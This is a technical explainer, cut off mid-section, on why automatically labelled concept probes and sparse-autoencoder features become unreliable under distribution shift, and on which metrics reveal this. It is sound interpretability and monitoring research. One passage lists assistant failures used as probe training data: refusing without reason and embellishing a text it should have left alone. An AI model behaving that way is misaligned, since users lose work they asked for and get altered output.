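# How reliable automatically labelled concepts are when interpretability probes meet new data

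## Concept probes, automatic labels and changes in data

A concept probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a given concept is present in the text the model is processing. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, use probes to inspect models, and developers increasingly run them as monitors on live traffic. One tool may hold thousands of probes, each with a human-readable name, or concept label, such as "medical advice" or "sarcasm". The full set of labels that a tool can report is its concept library.

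Very few teams can afford to pay people to name thousands of concepts, or to mark which of several million texts contain each one. Most have a language model do this work, which is called automatic labelling. A report that a concept is present then depends on a score and a name, and either can be wrong. These errors often show up when the tool is used on data unlike the data it was built on.

### Activations and linear probes

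A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token, and the next layer takes these vectors as input. The numbers are the model's activations. Llama-3-8B, one of the open models that *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses for its probes, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A token's vector depends on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's vector can carry information about the whole text.

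To train a linear probe, a researcher needs texts marked for the presence or absence of one concept. The researcher runs each text through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and keeps one vector per text from a chosen layer, commonly the last token's vector or the mean over all tokens. A fitting procedure then finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

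comes out close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for texts without it. Here $h$ is the text's vector and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Abdelwahab and colleagues read a score above 0.5 as presence. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far along that direction a text lies. Once the model has processed a text, the extra calculation costs almost nothing, which is much of the method's appeal for monitoring.

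If a probe predicts the labels on texts held back from training, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. This does not show that the model uses that information, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It also does not show which information the probe's score follows. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) describes this problem in terms of a nuisance attribute, a property distinct from the concept but possibly correlated with it. For example, the concept might be opinions of service and the nuisance attribute opinions of food. If most reviewers who disliked the food also disliked the service, a probe trained on the concept may largely be scoring opinions of food. Testing it on held-out reviews with the same correlation will not reveal this.

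### Sparse autoencoders

A probe starts from a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a few active features out of many thousands, in two steps:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a weight matrix, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The result, $f$, contains one number per feature. The decoder uses these numbers to approximate the original vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the feature values, which drives most features to zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial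 model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features.

Like a probe, a feature turns an activation vector into a score, but nobody has specified what the score should measure. After training, the feature has only an index number, so Templeton and colleagues had to look at the texts that activated feature 34M/31164353 before they could describe it as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of manual inspection infeasible for a typical SAE, which has 16,384 to 262,144 features.

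### From a concept to a probe

Probes get automatic labels in two main ways, which work in opposite directions. In the concept-first method, someone names a concept, a language model supplies the training examples, and the probe is named after that concept.

Abdelwahab and colleagues followed a fairly careful version of this procedure for four concepts, including ambition and envy. They defined each concept and collected short passages from old books as templates. For each template, one copy of a language model wrote a text modelled on it that contained the concept, and another copy wrote a matching text without the concept. A language model classifier then relabelled all the texts, because a generator does not reliably follow its instructions. Before training the probe, the team revised the classifier's instructions until it agreed with human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples,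 and kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels.

Errors can start with the concept's definition. If it is loose, the concept's boundary will depend on how the generator and the classifier interpret it, and the probe will reproduce that interpretation under the original name. Some labels can also be wrong, even with agreement above 90%. A probe can also rely on other properties that differ between the two groups of texts. If the texts with ambition are all longer or more cheerful than their matched counterparts, the probe can separate the groups by length or cheerfulness. The matched templates are meant to prevent this, but they control only the properties that the template fixes.

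Coverage is harder to check from inside the dataset. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, says that training data for monitoring probes is almost always synthetic because labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor. A generator given only a definition and one example will write the kinds of conversation it is most likely to produce. But an assistant can fail to follow an instruction in different ways, such as refusing without reason, drifting away from a document it was given, or embellishing a text it should have left alone. A probe trained on refusals may not score an embellishment correctly.

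A language model can also label existing texts instead of writing new ones. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs did this with a system called Atlas. A language model attached free-form tags to 44 million passages, a clustering program grouped the tags, and a language model named the groups. Merging the groups left over 33,000 concepts. The team then trained an annotator to assign these concepts to more than a trillion tokens of text. They warn that a language model can produce a fluent name for a group that has no coherent meaning. Atlas also treats any concept it did not assign to a passage as unlabelled, so the concept's absence is unverified. The annotator works from a text embedding, a general-purpose numerical summary of a passage, and does not use activations from the model under study.

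### From a feature to a name

The feature-first approach starts with something that already produces a score, usually an SAE feature or a single neuron. A program runs a large body of text through the model and collects the passages with the highest scores. A language model then reads these passages and writes a short description of what they share. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the approach to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It has since become the usual way to label SAE features, and public directories such as Neuronpedia publish the labels.

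Here the score exists before the name, and the name can fail to describe it in several ways. The feature may not correspond to a single concept. Kim and colleagues call a feature noisy when the texts that activate it have no coherent pattern. They also describe cases in which two features divide one concept arbitrarily, so that each covers some mathematical terms but not others. Each feature in such a pair looks sensible when inspected alone.

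Even a coherent feature may get a poor description. The language model that writes it can miss a surface pattern in the text, such as a shared word ending, or a contextual one, such as topic or tone. Feldhus and Kopf note that descriptions tend to be too broad and that they vary with the prompt and the model used.

The evidence also comes from one body of text and from the top of the score's range, whereas a tool may report the feature at much lower values. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) raises the related problem that a label may identify the right concept but omit the range over which the feature tracks it. If a feature labelled "deception" responds mainly to English, an auditor reading Serbian cannot tell that from the label. Studies sometimes make only modest claims for their labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software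 tools, describes its own as "brief interpretability anchors" and not as definitive names, but a user who sees only the label in a list cannot know this.

### One text and its five top concepts

Suppose that a tool has a library of 10,000 concepts, each with its own probe, and receives this invented message:

> The lift at the clinic has been broken since March. My mother is 81 and climbs three floors for her dialysis. Every week the office tells me the part is on its way.

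The tool runs the message through the language model, takes the mean activation vector at one layer, computes 10,000 scores from it and prints the five highest.

| Rank | Concept label | Score | What a careful reader would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chronic illness | 0.98 | present |
| 2 | building maintenance | 0.96 | present |
| 3 | flight delays | 0.93 | absent |
| 4 | care of elderly parents | 0.91 | present |
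| 5 | deception | 0.90 | open to dispute |

The third entry could have arisen if the generator's texts about flight delays were full of people waiting while staff made excuses, and the texts without the concept were contented travel diaries. The resulting score would then track complaints about waiting. Whether the fifth entry counts as deception depends on the definition. The office may be lying or the part may really be late, and the definition may or may not include a suspicion that the writer never states.

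Taken literally, the list means that none of the other 9,995 probes scored higher on this message than these five, and that each of the five named concepts is present in the message. The first statement is guaranteed by arithmetic, but the second is the one people rely on. It corresponds to what Templeton and colleagues call specificity, which means that when the feature is active, the relevant concept is reliably present in the context. Projects differ in how strongly a concept must be present to count. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, accept a concept that is at least minimally present in a passage, even if the passage is mainly about something else.

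The list also does not show that the language model used any of these concepts in composing a reply, or that the concepts below fifth place are absent. A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance of being right only if someone has calibrated the scores, that is, adjusted them to match actual frequencies. The tool would still have printed five names if the message had contained only one concept from the library, or none.

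Researchers also usually test probes differently from how the tool uses them. They rank many texts by their scores on one probe and report a measure such as AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it. The tool instead ranks 10,000 probes by their scores on a single message, so the natural measure is precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked items that are correct. For the message about the lift, precision at 5 is three fifths or four fifths, depending on whether one counts deception as correct.

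### How data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to make a probe or label and the data it is applied to. The relevant shifts differ in which part of the relation between $x$ and $y$ changes, where $x$ is a text and $y$ is whether it contains the concept.

New kinds of text cause covariate shift, a change in $p(x)$, the mix of texts, that leaves the right answer for any given text the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) produced this shift in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes on ordinary datasets and testing them on versions in another language, with altered names, or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. For probes in commercial use, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) singles out very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

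Prevalence is the share of texts in which a concept is present, $p(y)$. It can change even if the kinds of text with and without the concept stay the same. Suppose a bank trains a probe to detect reports of fraud, using equal numbers of messages with and without such reports, then applies it to an inbox where one message in 500 reports fraud. The fraud reports look the same as in training, but they make up a much smaller share of the messages. Probe datasets are commonly balanced like the bank's training set, including those built by Abdelwahab and colleagues and by Checkervarty. Testing on unbalanced data does not always involve a shift in prevalence. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but in each case used the same share in training and testing.

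The meaning of the concept can also change, which changes the correct answer for the same text. In Checkervarty's data, a reply is harmful if following it could plausibly injure a person. A financial firm might adopt that probe, keep the label "harmful", and expect it to cover advice that loses customers their savings. A reply that recommends putting everything into one company's shares would then change from a true negative to a false negative, even though the text, the activations and the score are the same.

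### A failed probe and a failed name

When a label turns out wrong on new data, the problem may be the score or the name. A probe fails when its score no longer tracks what it used to track. For example, a probe trained on the mean activation vectors of short messages might have a score that tracked mentions of an illness, so its name was a fair description on that data. In a 200-sentence transcript where only one sentence mentions an illness, that sentence contributes little to the mean, and the score may hardly change.

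New data can reveal that a name never described the score. The clearest example predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran questions from Quora through the model and looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of the final layer. These asked about the meaning of songs, so "song titles" would have been a natural name. When they ran Wikipedia sentences through the same unmodified model, the neuron was most active on sentences about historical events that opened with a date. On passages from novels, the top sentences described characters pulling documents, cards and radios out of bags and pockets.

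The neuron's calculation was the same throughout. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the pattern partly by the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection of text occupies its own region, and sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, so the most extreme sentences in any direction will usually appear to share a theme. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the pattern partly to the method of inspection, since a person who looks only at highly activating inputs never sees what else the neuron responds to.

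The two failures need different repairs. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish defects in an SAE's features, for which they suggest retraining or filtering, from defects in the explanations, which a better prompt may fix. Renaming neuron 221 would at least remove a false description, but renaming the illness probe would not make it work better on long transcripts. For that, it needs different training data or another way of combining the tokens. A change in prevalence or meaning can make a tool's list unreliable even when neither failure occurs, because the score may still track exactly what it did before and the name may still fit the old definition.

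Nuisance attributes make it hard to tell a probe that was mislabelled from one that has stopped working. If a probe for opinions of service was really scoring opinions of food, its label was wrong from the start, even though it would have passed every accuracy test on the original reviews. Its accuracy drops on new reviews that praise the food and complain about the waiter, as it would if the probe had stopped working. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence other than accuracy, such as how much the score changes when someone rewrites a review's remarks about the food but not those about the service.

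## Why the top labels can be wrong when average accuracy is high

A tool orders its list by comparing different probes' scores on a single text, and the probes' average AUROC doesn't measure how those scores compare. Most of the labels on a list can therefore be wrong even when every probe in the library has an AUROC of 0.98.

### Three measures of a ranking

Take one probe and a collection of texts. Text $i$ has the score $s_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it does not. There are $n_+$ texts with the concept and $n_-$ without it. AUROC is the share of pairs, one text from each group, that are in the right order, counting a tie as half:

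$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)$$

For the other two measures, sort the texts from the highest score to the lowest and write $y_{(j)}$ for the answer in place $j$. Precision at $k$ is then

$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_{(j)}$$

Average precision takes the precision at each place where a text with the concept turns up, and averages those values:

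$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_{(j)}\;P@j$$

It is a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, which many papers abbreviate to AUPRC.

Suppose that two of ten texts contain the concept and that they rank first and fourth. The first outscores all eight texts without the concept and the second outscores six of them, so 14 of the 16 pairs of a text with the concept and a text without it are in the right order, and AUROC is 0.875. Precision at 3 is one third. Average precision is the mean of 1 and 2/4, or 0.75. AUROC gives every pair the same weight, and in a collection of thousands of texts nearly all the pairs involve texts far below the top of the list.

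### Ranking by concept and ranking by text

A tool's scores form a grid with a row for each text and a column for each concept. A probe's AUROC is calculated from one column, while a text's list of top concepts is taken from one row. The invented grid below shows how the top concepts can be wrong even when the probes' AUROCs are high. Its scores are the values of $w \cdot h + b$ before the squashing function, which would not change their order.

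| Text | chronic illness | building maintenance | flight delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message about the clinic lift | 2.0 (present) | 1.5 (present) | 2.5 |
| Complaint from an airport | −1.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 (present) |
| Soup recipe | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Within each column, every text with the concept outscores every text without it, so all three probes have an AUROC of 1, and the library's average is also 1. But "flight delays" has the highest score in every row, so the top label is wrong for the clinic message and the recipe. Testing the probes on many more texts would not reveal these errors if each column stayed in order, because AUROC compares texts within a column, while the top label depends on comparing concepts within a row.

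Precision at $k$ can be computed along a column, which matters to someone searching an archive for examples of one concept, or along a row, which matters to someone reading a tool's list. The first two of the four mechanisms below cause errors even in a column, while the other two appear only when a tool compares concepts.

### Prevalence

At any threshold, a probe has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of texts with the concept that score above it, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of texts without the concept that do. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second over all thresholds. Each rate describes one group of texts alone, so neither changes when one group becomes larger and the other smaller. Precision depends on the sizes of both groups. If $p$ is the prevalence,

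$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

Take a probe that detects 90% of the texts with its concept and gives false alarms on 2% of the others.

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.83 |
| 0.5% | 0.18 |
| 0.2% | 0.08 |

If the bank's fraud probe had these rates, the first row would describe its results on the balanced test set, and the last row would describe its results on the bank's inbox, where one message in 500 reports fraud. In 10,000 inbox messages, the probe would catch 18 of the 20 fraud reports and raise about 200 false alarms, even though its AUROC would be the same as on the test set.

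To get back to a precision of 0.83 at a prevalence of 0.5%, the probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.0009, some 22 times lower. Measuring a rate that small takes a large test set. On 1,000 texts that lack the concept, the probe would produce about one false alarm on average, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.0009 from 0.002.

Prevalence also makes it hard to compare concepts with one another. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (recall being another name for TPR), is 0.87 for this probe at a prevalence of 10% and 0.31 at 0.5%. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, ran into this problem when they labelled SAE features without asking a language model for descriptions. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, through Google's Gemma 2 model and looked for features whose activity matched the tags that users had attached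 to the posts. Some tags were much more common than others, so the ordinary F1 score was a poor guide to which match was better. They used an adjusted score instead:

$$F1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the tag's actual frequency, and $\pi_0$ is a reference frequency used for all tags. The factor in front of $FP$ weights false positives as if every tag occurred at the reference frequency. With $\pi_0$ at 10%, the probe in the table scores 0.87 whatever its tag's actual frequency.

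The score depends a good deal on the reference frequency $\pi_0$. Jørgensen and Hansen chose 0.001, at which the same probe would score only 0.08. A value that low heavily penalises features that fire too readily. They suspect it worked well because people don't tag every topic they mention. Someone writing about applying for a doctorate may mention Europe without tagging it, so when a feature for Europe correctly fires, it counts as a false positive. A low $\pi_0$ favours features that fire only when a topic comes up repeatedly in a post.

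The adjusted score is also unstable for rare tags. In a simulation with 10,000 data points, it varied widely when few were positive, and Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 occurrences. The correction is therefore least reliable for the concepts where low prevalence causes the most error. It also assumes that TPR and FPR stay the same, but new kinds of text can change them.

### New false alarms at the top

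Suppose a probe for recipes makes no errors on cookery blogs and newspaper articles. Someone then runs it on 10,000 texts that include 100 recipes and, for the first time, 50 laboratory protocols. The protocols are full of measured quantities, heating times and instructions to stir, and all 50 score higher than any recipe. Every recipe still scores higher than the remaining 9,850 texts.

Each recipe still outscores 9,850 of the 9,900 texts that are not recipes, so AUROC is 9,850/9,900, or 0.995. But precision at 50 is zero, precision at 100 is one half, and average precision is 0.45. The 50 texts that outscore the recipes are half a percent of the batch. They fill the whole first page of results but lower AUROC by only 0.005.

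McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out why the measures react so differently. They wrote both as averages over thresholds $t$, where the thresholds are the scores of the texts that contain the concept:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

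The second formula divides the false positive rate by the share of all texts that score above the threshold. That share is small near the top of a ranking, so a false alarm there lowers AUPRC much more than one further down. In the recipe example, the false positive rate is 50/9,900 at every recipe's score, so AUROC is 1 minus 50/9,900, or about 0.995. AUPRC is the probe's precision averaged over all the recipes' scores. Precision rises from 1/51 at the highest-scoring recipe to 100/150 at the lowest, and the average is about 0.45.

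They also proved that when a text without the concept is ranked just above a text with it, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more if they are near the top. In the recipe example, the swap would raise AUROC by $1/(100 \times 9{,}900)$, about one millionth.

A concept's rarity does not by itself make AUPRC the better measure. McDermott and colleagues found the belief that it does in papers across machine learning and medicine, often with no citation or a wrong one. They argue that the choice should instead depend on which mistakes do the most harm. For a printed list of top items, those are the high-scoring false alarms. For a screening tool that must not miss a dangerous message, they are the low-scoring texts that contain the concept, which a measure focused on the top scores barely reflects.

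They also object that choosing by AUPRC can favour groups with more positives, which matters for collections with several kinds of text. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change to the ranking most improved one measure. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups about equally. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the experiment, AUROC fell in the other group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, and matched the simulations when the gap was larger. A developer who picks probes by average precision on a mixture of English and Serbian texts would therefore tend to favour performance in whichever language has more examples of the concept.

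### Library size

Suppose the text in one row contains exactly five of the concepts in a library. All scores are independent. Scores for absent concepts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and scores for the five present concepts follow $N(3,1)$. The chance that a present concept outscores an absent one is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives an AUROC of 0.983, regardless of how many concepts the library has.

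The top five do depend on it. For a library of $N$ concepts, one can estimate what they contain by finding the threshold $t$ above which five scores are expected in total:

$$(N-5)\,\bigl(1-\Phi(t)\bigr) + 5\,\Phi(3-t) = 5$$

The first term is the expected number of absent concepts above the threshold, and the second is the expected number of present concepts above it. With 1,000 concepts, the threshold is about 2.85, and roughly 2.2 absent and 2.8 present concepts exceed it. With 33,000 concepts, about the size of the Atlas library, the threshold rises to about 3.7, and only 1.2 of the five present concepts exceed it.

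| Concepts in the library | AUROC | Precision at 5 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.983 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.983 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.983 | 0.34 |
| 33,000 | 0.983 | 0.25 |

The probes in the last row are no worse than those in the first, but a larger library produces more scores for absent concepts, so the highest of those scores tend to be higher. The highest of 995 such scores is typically around 3.2, already above the average score of a concept that is present. For the 33,000-concept library to match the precision of the 1,000-concept one, the gap between the two means would have to grow from 3 to about 4, and AUROC would have to rise above 0.997. That would mean cutting the share of wrongly ordered pairs to about a seventh, even though the change in AUROC looks small.

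This is the prevalence problem again, with concepts in place of texts. Five concepts out of 1,000 is a prevalence of 0.5%, and five out of 33,000 is about 0.015%. Measuring AUROC along rows, one text at a time, would not be enough to catch the problem. In this model, that AUROC also averages 0.983, because most of the pairs it counts involve absent concepts that rank far below the top.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that five concepts are present, but a larger library may also contain more names that apply. If 25 of the 33,000 concepts were present in the text, precision at 5 would be nearly 0.8. A library that grows by splitting "illness" into fifty finer concepts, several of which fit the same message, would therefore have higher precision than one that grows by adding unrelated subjects. To find out which case applies, evaluators would need to estimate how many of a library's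 concepts a typical text contains, which requires checking far more names than the tool prints.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the probes' errors are independent. Probes for related concepts tend to score high together, so errors will cluster in certain texts. Some texts will get a nearly perfect list of labels and others a nearly useless one.

### Unequal offsets

The last mechanism appeared in the small grid above, where "flight delays" scored higher than its neighbours on every text. Suppose the library of 1,000 concepts behaves as just described on the data its makers used, but on new data every score for 20 particular concepts is 4 higher. None of those 20 concepts is present in the text being examined. A nuisance attribute could cause this shift. If the new data are all court judgments, and the probes for those 20 concepts respond partly to formal language, all 20 scores will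 be higher on every judgment.

Each text's score for concept $c$ changes from $s_{ic}$ to $s_{ic}+a_c$. Adding the same constant to the whole column doesn't change the order of the texts in it, so AUROC for every concept stays at 0.983. But within each text's row, the 20 shifted concepts now average 4, while the concepts that are present average 3, so the shifted concepts take nearly all the places in the top-five list. Precision at 5 drops from roughly 0.56 to roughly 0.04, or about one correct name in every four or five lists.

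AUROC along the row would still be high, at 0.968. A present concept outscores a shifted one only 24% of the time, but only 20 of the 995 absent concepts are shifted, so they lower the average very little.

The damage depends on the size of the shift. With an offset of 2 instead of 4, precision at 5 would be roughly 0.4. A shift like this can be noticed because the same few wrong names keep appearing at the top of lists for quite different texts. Subtracting each concept's average score on the new data would undo a constant shift, if there is enough new data to estimate the average. Testing on the old and new texts separately would not reveal the shift, but pooling them into one test set could, because old texts with the concept would then be compared with new texts without it.

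The same argument applies to the spread of the scores. If one probe's scores vary twice as much as the others', that probe will reach the top of the list more often, whether or not its concept is present. Doubling all of a probe's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged too.

### When the top is the better part

These mechanisms can make the top of a ranking unreliable, but there is good evidence that the top is sometimes the most reliable part. The mechanisms therefore don't show that high scores are generally worse evidence than middling ones.

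In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token by the product of its activation vector and a concept vector. They compared tokens inside passages that express a concept with tokens from samples that do not contain it, and the two distributions mostly overlapped. On a set of labelled images, where small patches of the picture serve as tokens, only about 40% of the tokens showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it, even at the best layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. But most images with the concept had at least one token that high. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the dog's region scored fairly high for both "person" and "animal", but the extreme scores appeared only for "animal".

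The detector built from this reports a concept if a text's highest-scoring token passes a threshold. The table gives F1 scores on three text collections, averaged over concepts, with more weight on common ones. The summary token's vector represents the whole text.

| Score used for the whole text | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
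| Summary token | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

For most concepts, detection was best when the threshold admitted only the top 5% to 10% of the tokens that express the concept. Lower thresholds let in too many tokens that don't express it. Goldberg and colleagues explain this pattern through attention, which lets tokens in a language model exchange information. They prove that an attention component aligned with a concept widens the existing gaps between tokens' scores, fastest at the top when the distribution is already skewed in that direction. SAE features were an exception and detected concepts about as well at every threshold, possibly because SAE training already drives most values to zero.

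These results concern ranking within each concept. The detector sets a separate threshold for each concept, using examples in which people have marked that concept, and never compares a score for "joy" with a score for "anger", so unequal offsets between concepts could not have affected the results. The test examples also came from the same collections as those used to set the thresholds. Even the best method reached only 0.45 on emotions, so the "cleanest signal" is only cleaner than weaker signals and can still give a wrong label.

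Labelling a text by its highest-scoring token also produces more false positives as texts get longer. Suppose each token in a text without the concept has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others. A 100-token text would then produce a false positive about 1% of the time, and a 5,000-token text about 39% of the time. A threshold set on short messages would therefore need to be higher for long documents.

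*Beyond frequency measures* (Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn, 2026) gives a second example, from outside interpretability. It looked for scientific terms whose meaning had changed, using a language model called SciBERT to produce a vector for each use of a term in astrophysics papers from 2010 and 2024, and in speech and language processing papers from 2010 and 2020. Its most successful measure of change was a version of Hotelling's $T^2$, which is the distance between a term's average vectors in the two periods, scaled by how much the individual vectors vary. Experts in each field marked which terms had really changed meaning.

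A ranking can also be poor overall but good at the top, the reverse of the recipe example. Of the 20 highest-ranked terms, 75% had changed in astrophysics and 70% in language processing, compared with 27% and 34% of the terms in the full sets. Over the whole ranking, the Spearman correlation between the score and the experts' answers was only 0.132 and 0.129. For a yes-or-no answer, and ignoring ties in the score, that correlation equals $\sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\,(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac{1}{2})$, where $p$ is the share of terms that had changed. The AUROC was therefore about 0.59 and 0.58.

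The reliable part of the list was short. In astrophysics, precision fell to 60% at 50 terms and 40% at 100. The first 100 terms included 40 of the 133 changed terms. Of the remaining 398, 93 had changed, and this 23% rate is slightly below the rate in the full set, so the ranking contained almost no usable information after the first 100 terms.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version of the score based on statistical significance. They shuffled the time periods 1,000 times and checked how often chance produced a shift as large. In astrophysics, this version raised the correlation over the whole ranking to 0.168 but cut precision at 20 from 75% to 35%. Someone choosing between the two scores by overall correlation would have picked the one with the worse top 20.

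This study also ranks by concept, or nearly so, since it orders many terms by one score. It does not compare thousands of differently named scores in one list. The high precision may also have a cause other than changes in meaning. Among the terms that had changed, $T^2$ correlated at 0.65 and 0.69 with a term's growth in popularity, and ranking by popularity growth alone was just as precise over the first 20 terms in astrophysics. Growth in use may explain much of the precision, just as opinions of food might explain much of the precision of a probe for opinions of service. Such a score could wrongly give top ranks to terms that grew popular without changing their meaning.

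### Testing the measures themselves

The four mechanisms all concern whether the score ranks texts or concepts correctly, assuming the concept's name is right. A measure can also fail to give a lower score when the name is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 measures for this failure, using neurons and linear probes from vision and language models. The test starts with a unit, a correct description of it, and marks showing which inputs contain the concept. It then alters the marks in one of two ways. Deleting a random half of the positive marks imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. Doubling the number of positive marks by adding random ones imitates a name that is too broad. To pass, a measure had to lower its score by a small fixed margin in more than 90% of cases.

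The usual AUROC of a probe, with the unit's activation as the prediction and the concept as the truth, failed the first test because it detected the missing marks in only 53% of cases on real units. A simulation with a perfect neuron shows why. Deleting half of the marks lowers AUROC by 0.17 if the concept is present in about half of all inputs, but by only 0.0003 if it is present in one input in 1,000. The inputs that lost their marks now count as false alarms, but when the concept is rare they are a tiny fraction of the negatives. Average precision drops by 0.5 for the same rare concept.

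A label that is too narrow may lower a probe's AUROC only slightly. Suppose a probe responds to every complaint about waiting, such complaints are rare, and half of them are about flights. If the probe were labelled "flight delays" and tested on that concept, its AUROC would be above 0.999, even though about half of its highest-scoring texts would have nothing to do with flights.

Precision among the highest-scoring inputs has the opposite weakness. It passed the test with deleted marks but failed the one with added marks in 100% of cases. (The study calls it recall, because it treats the neuron's activity as the truth that the description has to predict.) For example, a neuron might fire on pets, and six images might show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three images that activate the neuron all contain both a pet and an animal, so "pet" and "animal" each score 100%.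 Adding marks to inputs that don't activate the neuron can't lower the score. A tool could likewise reach a high precision at 5 by printing names so general that they fit almost any text.

Five measures passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of inputs with both the concept and a high activation, divided by the number with either. AUPRC here treats the neuron's activity as the truth. Average precision, as researchers normally compute it for a probe, also passed on real units but failed in simulation when exactly half the inputs had the concept. Cosine similarity has a weakness that the tests did not reveal. Adding 1 to every activation in one set of concept neurons left it almost unable to match neurons with their descriptions.

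The choice of inputs can also make a sound measure unreliable. To save effort, researchers studying automatic labelling often compute a correlation on a sample that is half top-scoring inputs and half random ones. When a concept is rare, the random half contains hardly any further examples of it, so the correlation behaves much like precision among the top-scoring inputs. Correlation passed both tests on a uniform sample, but it failed the test with added marks on a half-top, half-random sample.

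*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also compares metrics on units whose function was already known, mostly in the output layers of image and text classifiers. It tests how well each metric scores correct pairs of unit and description above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, against 0.84 for AUPRC, 0.76 for the usual AUROC and 0.67 for precision among the top inputs. Units deeper inside a model and SAE features may behave differently.

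The measures that did well take more work to compute, because they require checking whether the concept is present in inputs that scored low. Checking 10,000 concepts against 1,000 texts takes ten million judgements. Precision at 5 for the same texts takes 5,000, which people could make in a few weeks, but it doesn't account for concepts that are present and that the tool failed to list. At the larger scale, the judge is almost always another language model, and its mistakes affect the measured precision.

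## Audits of labels by language models and people

Auditors can rarely check more than a small share of the labels that a tool prints. They usually run the tool on a random sample of texts and have a person or a language model (called an LLM judge) compare each printed label with its text. The share of labels that the checker accepts estimates precision at $k$. This estimate can be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative by chance or because the checker made mistakes.

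### Sampling the printed labels

Suppose a checker accepts 80 of 100 labels. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the range of true rates compatible with that result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

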